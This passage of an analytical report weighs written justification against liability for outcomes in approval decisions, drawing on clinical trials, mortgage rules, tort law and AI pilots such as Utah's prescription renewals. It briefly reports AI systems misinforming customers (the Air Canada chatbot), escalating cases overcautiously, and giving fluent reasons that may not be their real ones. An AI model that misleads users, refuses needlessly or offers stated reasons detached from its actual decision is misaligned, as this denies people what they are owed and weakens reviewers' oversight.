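For now, the shift in health insurance is best treated as a prediction from incentives, and its size is unknown. The survey of health plans counts the plans that use AI for approvals, but not how many approvals were wrong. Washington's annual reports will show whether total approvals rise, but a rise could mean fewer wrongful refusals, more wrongful approvals or both. The first report was due in October 2026 and covers the year before the law took effect, so it can serve as a baseline.

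Drug regulation offers some indirect evidence. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that, after the 1992 law gave the FDA deadlines, drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the finding. If it is right, pressure to decide quickly led to some approvals that more time would have prevented. But the deadlines applied to every decision, so the finding is evidence about haste and does not isolate the effect of requiring explanations only for refusals.

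An insurer could measure the shift by giving clinicians a random sample of the requests its AI system approved, without telling them the outcome, and counting how many they would have refused. Repeating this before and after a rule change would show whether wrongful approvals had become more common. Washington already requires insurers to review their AI systems' performance and outcomes, and this would fit within that duty, but the Act does not require them to publish what they find.

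## The case for judging outcomes instead of paperwork

When approvers are liable for outcomes, they pay if an approval causes harm, but they can decide however they like, with as much paperwork as they find useful. This is attractive because it gives them their own reason to check their decisions. An insurer that had to compensate patients for complications from unnecessary surgery would want to know how often its AI system approved such surgery, even if no law required it to check.

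People who favour judging outcomes doubt that paperwork does much good, because an approver who knows what an inspector wants to read can write it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the complaint that procedural rules turn into rituals, which employees follow and then use to excuse poor results. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) warns that managers who must justify a decision may favour whatever style of reasoning their colleagues accept. In an advertising agency, they might rely on numbers in the research department and on personal judgment in the creative department.

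Good paperwork can also protect a bad decision. For example, the American safe harbour for mortgages can protect a lender that approved a loan despite knowing about the borrower's heavy medical bills. A lender that had to pay for the outcome would have a strong financial reason to take those bills into account.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, an approver pays for the harm its approvals cause, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the burden of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. The rule that a check is worth making when c is less than p × H rests on the same comparison.

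Suppose a platform gives a million approvals, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong one does 50 units of harm, for a total of 500,000. A check that costs 0.3 units per approval and catches 80% of the wrong ones would cost 300,000 and prevent 400,000 of harm, so the platform should run it. The remaining 2,000 wrong approvals would still do 100,000 of harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss, because the platform took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the platform bears it and can spread it over all its customers at 0.1 units per approval.

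Negligence and strict liability both give the platform a reason to make the check, but negligence works only if a court can later determine what the check would have cost and what it would have caught. The platform knows both much better than the court does. Under strict liability, the court only has to decide whether the approval caused the harm, and the platform has a reason to look for better checks that no court has heard of. Unlike strict liability, negligence also gives someone who takes reasonable care no reason to count the remaining harm when deciding how much of a risky activity to do, as Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

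Courts that apply negligence also know the outcome before they judge how careful the approver was. In 1988, Baron and Hershey asked 20 people to rate medical decisions, such as whether to operate, and found that people rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Under strict liability, courts don't have to judge how careful the approver was, but that doesn't help an employee whose manager treats a bad result as proof of a bad decision.

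A serious weakness of strict liability is that the approver bears all of the harm but often receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a correct approval is worth 1, the approver keeps 0.2 as a fee, and a harmful one does 50 in damage. Under full liability, the approver would approve only when p, the chance of harm, is below 0.4%, while the cost rule would allow approval up to about 2%. A lender can reduce this problem by charging more for riskier loans. A pharmacist who earns a fixed fee cannot, and would probably turn away more patients in pain.

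Liability becomes too weak when victims do not collect damages. If harm is spread thinly over many people, few will find it worth suing. Suppose the approver keeps the whole benefit of 1 but only one victim in ten sues. It then expects to pay 5 for each wrong approval instead of 50, and will approve whenever p is below about 17%. Delay has a similar effect, because a victim who falls ill 15 years later may be unable to trace the cause, or may find that the company no longer exists.

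A company also cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects care. Suppose a firm with assets of 35 is considering the same check for a single approval. Under strict liability, the check lowers the firm's expected payment from 0.35 to 0.07. That saving of 0.28 is less than the check's cost of 0.3, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, making the check removes the firm's liability and saves 0.35, so the firm makes it. Strict liability can therefore produce less care than negligence when the harm is larger than the defendant's assets.

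Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer could pay damages that the firm could not. But before setting a price, the insurer would want to know how the firm makes its decisions, and would probably ask for records. This would bring back some of the paperwork, although the insurer would have a financial reason to ask only for records that predict losses.

### What the experiments found

How people react to liability for outcomes also affects whether it improves their decisions. Psychologists have studied this by telling some people they will have to explain how they reached a judgment (process accountability) and others that only their results will count (outcome accountability).

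Early results favoured process accountability. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, participants estimated how likely it was that other people held certain attitudes. Those who expected to explain their reasoning gave better-calibrated probabilities, so what they called 70% likely was true closer to 70% of the time. Judging people on outcomes gave them a reason to be accurate without showing them how.

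Lerner and Tetlock were more cautious in their 1999 review of this research, concluding that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience believes. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and reasoning than about any particular conclusion. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

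Few official records meet these conditions. In most of the experiments that Patil and colleagues reviewed, participants did not know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any objection. A pharmacist writing a note for the DEA knows much better what the reader wants. Patil and colleagues also suspect that experimenters treated the process group with more respect, because they invited that group to an interview about their thinking but often offered the outcome group only a bonus. The early studies are therefore weak evidence for compulsory forms.

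Later work found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies. Process accountability improved judgments when people could weigh each piece of information separately, but it had no such advantage when the pieces interacted in complicated ways.

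Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found that having to explain judgments did not make them more accurate in either of two kinds of task. In one experiment, 144 people learned to judge how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them. On new bugs, this group's average error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, against 5.5 for people who explained nothing, but the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. A second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler task, gave a similar result. Everyone earned money for accurate answers, so these experiments suggest that a duty to explain may add little when people already have an incentive to be accurate.

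The largest test favoured judging people on outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for process, outcomes or both. Participants all took the same training and estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. Half of the process score came from activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of each participant's written explanations.

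The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect to 2 for the worst possible. On a question with two answers, a forecast of 75% for the correct one scores 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. The process group scored 0.330, the outcome group 0.277, and the group accountable for both 0.297. On two-answer questions, the gap between the process and outcome groups is like the difference between always giving the correct answer 59% and always giving it 63%. The gap also grew over the ten months. Process accountability did, however, produce explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

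Feedback may explain part of the gap. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while the process group learned the answers but did not get accuracy scores until the end. Few approvers get feedback that often. A mortgage lender waits years to find out whether it was right to approve a loan, and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The tournament is therefore better evidence for approvals such as card payments, where fraud usually comes to light within weeks, than for mortgages or arms exports.

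Evidence from real approvers is scarce. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga asked professional loan officers to choose between pairs of fictional companies under low or high accountability, but the sample was too small to show a clear effect. Sluga's wider set of experiments gave no reason to prefer process accountability to outcome accountability. There is better evidence that some kind of accountability helps. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, Schillemans (2022) found that professional regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer and remembered a case more accurately.

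### Who pays when an AI system says yes

None of these experiments tested an AI system. An AI system has no money to lose, so liability can work only through the people and companies behind it, and courts have to decide which of them is responsible for what the system does.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not allow this, according to another page of the website, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered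 Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not apply strict liability. The distinction made little practical difference, because the airline had not explained how the chatbot worked and Rivers did not discuss what a more careful airline would have done. Business Law Today cautions that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court.

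American courts have begun to address similar questions, mostly in early rulings that did not decide whether anyone had to pay. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening them. The applicants argued that Workday's tool acted as the employers' agent, so Workday could be liable as well as the employers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against a chatbot company over her son's suicide.

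Another case concerned who can authorize an agent's actions. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into its users' Amazon accounts. The users had asked the agent to log in, but Amazon had not agreed. Perplexity's appeal was pending in June.

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature passed it as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Labour unions supported it, while the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

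AB 316 does not create strict liability. If a company's agent pays a fraudster with a customer's money, the customer still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as negligence. The company can still present evidence about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. It cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, so it may instead argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Courts will have to decide how different those arguments are.

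Members of Congress have proposed opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish specified technical documents. Supporters of outcome liability object to this kind of safe harbour because a well-documented system can still give dangerous advice.

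### The European rules on defective products

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

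Under the directive, victims can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. The directive does not cover pure financial loss, so Moffatt or a borrower with an unaffordable loan would have to rely on other law.

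Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, or on the importer or another representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A clinic that only uses someone else's AI system is not normally liable under the directive, but one that develops a system for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract. If a hacker exploits a defect, the hacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

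Victims generally lose the right to claim ten years after a product comes onto the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a separate scheme, but they do not have to. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. This defence may matter a great deal for AI systems, whose makers often cannot predict how they will fail. Member states can remove it in some circumstances.

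Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that the directive's rules on evidence exist because manufacturers know far more about their products than the people those products injure. Suppose an AI system approves a painkiller for a patient who already takes a blood thinner, and the patient suffers internal bleeding. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the system's manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as a log of what the system checked. The request must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

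If the log shows that the clinic left the blood thinner off the patient's medication list, the manufacturer can use it to argue that the system was not defective. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the log, the court must presume a defect. Because bleeding is a typical result of approving that combination, the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer could try to rebut both presumptions.

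Failing to keep a log can weaken a manufacturer's position in court, even though the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. A court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and that proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex. A missing log makes that difficulty easier to show and leaves the manufacturer with less evidence for its defence.

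Air Canada had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. It disputed Moffatt's claim but gave no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the C$380 that Moffatt said an employee had quoted. Companies that must answer for outcomes therefore have a reason to keep records, even where no rule requires them to justify an approval in writing.

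## Whether written justification changes what people approve

The case for written justification assumes that people decide differently when they have to state their reasons. Those who prefer to judge approvals by their outcomes doubt this, and the laboratory studies did not settle it. Studies of doctors and mortgage lenders provide better evidence because they cover real approvals.

### Antibiotics for colds

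Antibiotics do nothing for colds, flu and most cases of bronchitis, but many doctors prescribe them anyway. The closest thing to a direct test of written justification is a 2016 trial by Meeker, Linder and colleagues, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All of them received guideline training, and the researchers randomly assigned each practice to get none, some or all of three prompts for 18 months.

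When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, "accountable justification" prompted them to write a reason, which would go into the patient's record. If they left the text box blank, the record would read "no justification given". They did not have to write anything if they cancelled the order. The "suggested alternatives" prompt offered other treatments. "Peer comparison" was a regular email that compared each clinician with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

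In practices with the justification prompt, clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 23.2% of visits for these infections before the prompt and 5.2% after 18 months. More than half of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the rate in the control practices also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%. The extra fall was 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), or about 70 fewer unnecessary prescriptions per 1,000 visits.

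Peer comparison led to an extra drop of 5.2 points. Suggested alternatives led to an extra drop of 5.0 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The uncertainty ranges for justification and peer comparison overlap a great deal, so the trial does not show which works better.

The large fall in the control group shows how much people change their behavior when they know they are being monitored. An earlier pilot of the same three prompts, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, had the same problem to a greater degree. Prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, and the researchers could not link the fall to any of the prompts.

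The researchers then turned off the prompts and followed the clinicians for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control group it kept falling, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prescribing in the peer comparison group also rose, from 4.8% to 6.3%, but remained significantly lower than in the control group.

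The justification prompt seems to have deterred clinicians while it was in place, but not to have created a lasting habit. The researchers suspected that clinicians soon noticed the prompts had stopped. The clinicians were volunteers, so they may have cared more about the problem than most doctors do. The main result counts only antibiotics given for infections that do not need them, so it cannot show whether the prompt also discouraged doctors from prescribing antibiotics that patients needed.

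### The same idea for tests and opioids

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell et al., 2024) tested a similar prompt on unnecessary care for older patients. The trial covered 371 clinicians at 60 practices. All the practices received brief education, and half also received alerts. One alert appeared when a doctor ordered a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or older. According to Medical Xpress (2024), it stated that no guideline recommended the test and that, without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record".

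After 18 months, the annual number of PSA tests had fallen by 8.7 more per 100 patients than with education alone (Medical Xpress, 2024). Unnecessary urine tests in older women had fallen by 5.5 per 100. Overtreatment of diabetes, where doctors give older patients more blood-sugar-lowering drugs than they need, had fallen by only 1.4. A doctor can skip a test by doing nothing, but cutting back a diabetes drug means changing a treatment the patient is used to.

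These alerts also gave doctors guideline recommendations and warnings about harms, so the trial does not isolate the effect of having to write a reason. ACDIS's *Reducing overtreatment in geriatric patients may take sustained effort, research shows* reports that a year after the alerts stopped, PSA testing and diabetes overtreatment had rebounded, but the reduction in urine tests had lasted.

The opioid trial was less encouraging. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 22,616 patients with new back pain, joint pain or headaches who had not taken opioids in the past year. Every clinician at the 48 practices saw a short guideline when ordering an opioid. Some also had to type a justification, some received monthly emails comparing them with colleagues, and some got both.

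After adjusting for differences between practices, the researchers estimated that the justification requirement cut the odds of an opioid prescription by 26%. But the confidence interval ran from a cut of 54% to an increase of 18%, so the result is not good evidence for or against an effect. Doctors prescribed opioids to only 3.1% of these patients, compared with the 15–20% the researchers had expected, so there were few prescriptions for any prompt to prevent.

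Another difference from the antibiotic trial was that the health systems' computing committees asked the researchers not to note in the record that a clinician had given no justification. A clinician who left the box empty therefore risked much less embarrassment.

The emails were associated with 40% lower odds of a prescription, but the estimate was just as large for the months before the researchers had sent any. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have changed their prescribing because they knew the emails were coming. The practices assigned to receive emails may also have prescribed fewer opioids already, but the researchers lacked reliable data from before the trial to check.

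Across all four groups, clinicians who saw the guideline after entering an opioid order went ahead 88% of the time. Only 3% opened the menu of other treatments. The 88% leaves out any clinician who decided against an opioid earlier to avoid the alert, so it understates the deterrent effect. Lussier, Hamm and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician perceptions of electronic health record and email nudge interventions*, analysed 77 interviews from the trial. The clinicians liked the prompts but did not think the prompts had directly affected their own prescribing, and felt they should be aimed at colleagues who prescribed a lot.

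### Mortgages above the debt limit

The American ability-to-repay rule is a much harsher test, because borrowers can sue. The best evidence comes from a study comparing large mortgages on either side of the old 43% debt limit. Lenders had to verify income and debts on both sides, and the main difference was the threat of a lawsuit. The comparison therefore shows the effect of letting borrowers challenge the paperwork in court, rather than the effect of the paperwork itself.

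DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019) estimate in *Regulating Household Leverage* that, besides the 15% of affected lending that disappeared, another 20% of loans moved from above the limit to just below it. This was a strong reaction to a small legal risk. By January 2019 no borrower had sued under the rule, and the CFPB had estimated that the expected cost of lawsuits would raise interest rates by only 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points.

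The share of lending above the limit fell most among lenders that relied on brokers or other outside firms to collect the borrower's documents. DeFusco and colleagues think this is because the lender or investor who ends up with the loan bears the legal risk but cannot be sure that someone else's paperwork is sound. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because they could not identify individual lenders.

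The CFPB's own *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) found a larger effect in a narrower group. Among home-purchase applications that were above the limit and did not qualify for an exemption, the rule eliminated between 63% and 70% of those that nine large lenders would otherwise have approved. Some of these applicants may have found another lender or taken a smaller loan, which would help explain why the figure for the whole market is lower.

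Lenders do not seem to have become better at identifying borrowers who could not repay. Approval rates fell at every level of income and creditworthiness, and the average credit score of rejected applicants rose. Among loans made above the limit without an exemption, the share at least 60 days late within two years stayed at 0.6%. The CFPB concluded that lenders were probably trying to avoid lawsuits rather than bad loans.

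In the rule's defence, a late-payment rate of 0.6% leaves little room for improvement, and the rate on comparable exempt loans rose from 0.6% to 1.0% over the same period. The rule took effect in 2014, when lenders were already cautious, and a duty to document might matter far more in a boom. Of the mortgages made in 2005–2007 that went into foreclosure within two years, 50–60% had features that the rule bans or restricts, such as little or no proof of the borrower's income. Those loans had mostly disappeared before the rule took effect, so nobody has been able to observe whether it would have stopped them.

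The debt limit alone would have had a smaller effect. DeFusco and colleagues project that applying it to the whole market would have lowered the five-year default rate on loans from 2007 and 2008 by about 0.2 percentage points. The actual rate for 2007 loans reached 24%.

### Looking up the patient

Many American states have gone beyond asking doctors for reasons and require them to look up a patient in the state's prescription database before prescribing an opioid. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) found that when doctors had to use the database, the share of opioid patients who got prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by about 15%. Databases that doctors were free to ignore had no measurable effect. The requirement also worked better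 when it covered prescriptions in general than when doctors had to check only if they were suspicious.

*Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2024) attributes most of the fall in opioid prescribing under Kentucky's requirement to the hassle of checking the database. Looking someone up takes time, and a busy doctor might prescribe less to avoid the trouble. The information itself could also reduce prescribing, because a doctor who sees that a patient already has four other prescribers has a good reason to refuse. To separate the two explanations, the study looked at patients with no recent opioid history, for whom the database held little information, and found that prescribing to them fell too. The information did help doctors concentrate their cuts on the riskier patients.

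Some patients who cannot get a prescription turn to illegal drugs. Kim (2021), in *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic*, found that heroin deaths rose after states made doctors use the database. Illegal fentanyl was also spreading in those years, at different speeds in different states, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise the requirement caused. But a refusal that sends someone to a heroin dealer is a bad outcome even if it removes a suspicious prescription from the records. This harm counts towards B in the cost rule, and it will not show up in a study that measures only prescriptions.

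### Alerts that clinicians click past

Hospital computers also warn clinicians about allergies, high doses and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. A more recent review, cited in *Rationale and design of the Novel Uses of adaptive Designs to Guide Provider Engagement in Electronic Health Records*, found that 57% of studies of such tools reported some influence on clinicians, with an average change of less than 5%.

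Requiring a reason does not necessarily help. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle et al., 2007) examined about 292,000 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres. For the most serious alerts, clinicians had to give a reason, which a pharmacist would see when checking the order. In 53% of these cases the entry was "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons were useful to the pharmacist.

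Many overrides are correct, though. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts they saw, and that about half of those overrides were judged appropriate. A clinician may be right to dismiss a drug interaction alert, for example, because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But a clinician who is right to dismiss one alert after another will probably read the next one less carefully.

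*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of an alert that nearly blocked clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians who received the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

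### What the effective duties had in common

No study separately varied who reads the justification, how often one is required and how easy it is to decline. Any explanation of what makes a duty to justify effective therefore has to compare trials of quite different decisions, though some patterns are still fairly clear.

Written justification seems to need a consequence for leaving it out, as well as a reader. The pharmacists at Veterans Affairs could read the override reasons, but a clinician who gave none could still prescribe the drugs. In the antibiotic trial, leaving the box blank put an embarrassing sentence in the patient's record, and in the mortgage market, a missing justification could cause a lender to lose a lawsuit. The reader may not need to read much. Nobody has shown that colleagues read the antibiotic notes, and no borrower had sued, but clinicians and lenders changed their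 behaviour because colleagues might read the notes and borrowers might sue.

How often prompts appear also matters. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that among 112 primary care clinicians, the chance of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The antibiotic prompt appeared only for a few infections, and the guidelines nearly always supported it.

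A doctor could decline the antibiotic with a click, and a patient with a cold would recover anyway, but a patient in pain still needs some treatment. Offering more alternatives may help doctors decline in such cases. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomized trial with 402 doctors, 62% switched to another treatment when an alert offered at least two alternatives, compared with 44% when it offered one. The suggested alternatives in the antibiotic and opioid trials achieved less, so this result is promising but not settled.

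Much of the effect seems to come from making approval more troublesome. Suppose that justifying an approval costs the approver w. The cost rule then allows approval only if

p × H < (1 − p) × B − w

which is the same as p < (B − w) / (B + H). With H = 50, B = 1 and w = 0.5, the highest acceptable chance of a wrong approval falls from about 2% to about 1%. This stops some wrongful approvals, but at least 98 in every 100 of the newly refused applicants should have been accepted. It is a reasonable description of what happened to borrowers above the debt limit.

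The antibiotic prompt avoided this problem because it appeared only where almost every approval was wrong. Requiring a justification can also discourage bad approvals more than good ones if the bad ones are harder to justify. A doctor with a sound reason can type it in ten seconds, while one without has to invent something and sign it.

### AI systems as approvers

An AI system does not feel embarrassed when a colleague reads its weak excuse. It can also write a plausible reason for almost any approval in a second or two, so w in the formula is close to zero whether or not the approval is sound. A requirement copied from the antibiotic trial would therefore lose its deterrent effect and most of its ability to distinguish good approvals from bad ones. Reviewers might even be worse off than the Veterans Affairs pharmacists, who could at least see when nobody had given a reason.

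Writing reasons first could still change an AI system's decision in another way. A language model bases each word on the words before it, so any reasons it writes before deciding can influence the decision. Researchers need to test AI systems to find out whether this improves approvals, because trials with doctors can't answer that. Whether the stated reasons are the real ones is a separate question.

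The duty to look something up should carry over better to AI systems. An AI system that has to query a prescription database gets facts it would otherwise lack, and ordinary software can block the prescription until the query has been made. The hassle that drove most of the decline in Kentucky would largely disappear, but the effect of the information would remain. The system would probably refuse fewer prescriptions overall, but be more accurate about which ones to refuse.

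Liability should also affect AI approvals, because it acts on the company. Lenders changed their policies in response to a small legal risk, and a company can change an AI system's threshold more easily than it can retrain hundreds of loan officers. As with human approvals, the danger is that the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits may be to refuse a whole category of people.

Reviewers' attention is likely to be scarce. If an AI system gives 10,000 approvals a day and each justification takes two minutes to read, the company needs about 42 people reading for eight hours a day. They would soon stop reading carefully, as clinicians do when they see too many alerts. It makes more sense for reviewers to read a random sample, plus the cases where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm.

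Researchers are testing a version of this with human approvers. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial in which a machine-learning model identifies patients with an elevated risk of overdose. Doctors have to justify an opioid prescription only for those patients, and only if it is new, the dose is high, or the patient is also taking a benzodiazepine.

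## How well AI systems decide what to approve

An AI system can justify almost any approval, so someone has to check how often its approvals are right. Utah is doing this with prescription renewals. Researchers have also run controlled tests on invented cases, where they know the correct answer in advance.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI system to handle prescription renewal requests from patients in Utah. The system verifies the earlier prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and whether the drug still works, and checks for interactions with other drugs. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system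 is not allowed to renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Software has no medical licence, so Doctronic needed an exemption. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of the relevant licensing rules for 12 months, as long as the company follows the agreed safeguards. The state also will not discipline a clinician who relies on the system, acts only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Patients can still sue the company if a prescription renewal harms them.

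The pilot has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, according to Healthesystems. In the third phase, they check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that physicians will review 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker test. If the system renewed 720 prescriptions and 1% of them were mistakes, a full review would include all seven or so mistakes, while a 10% sample would probably include at most one.

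Every month, Doctronic must tell Utah how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns about. Utah will have the kind of figures on AI approvals that Washington State does not collect from health insurers.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from an AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal was fine, so at least one physician supported 97% of the renewal recommendations.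 The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who judged 31% of these escalations overcautious.

Of every 100 requests, the AI system renewed about 72 and escalated about 28. The first physician accepted about 66 of the renewals, only the second physician accepted another four, and neither accepted the remaining two. About 19 of the escalations were appropriate and nine were not.

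A patient whose case the system escalates gets a telehealth appointment, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), so an unnecessary escalation takes time but need not deny the patient the drug. If 9% of the renewals the system recommends are wrong, approving them without a further check makes sense only if a wrong renewal does less than about ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 3%, the limit is about 32 times. Renewing a stable patient's blood pressure pill may well fall within either limit, but renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started bleeding probably would not.

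Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. The first phase was meant to end after 250 patients and was still running in August, so the figures probably cover a few hundred requests at most. With 180 recommended renewals, for example, the 91% could be off by about four percentage points in either direction through chance alone.

The 97% figure is also too high. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the system, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If physicians differ this often, a second physician would presumably have questioned some of the renewals that the first one accepted. Utah's later slides, *Healthcare AI*, make a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agree with the system about as often as they agree with one another.

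Both figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. A harder problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease, the physician could agree with the system's decision even though it was wrong.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about the pilot but weak evidence about the AI system, because a physician had authorized every prescription.

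### The dispute over the pilot

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

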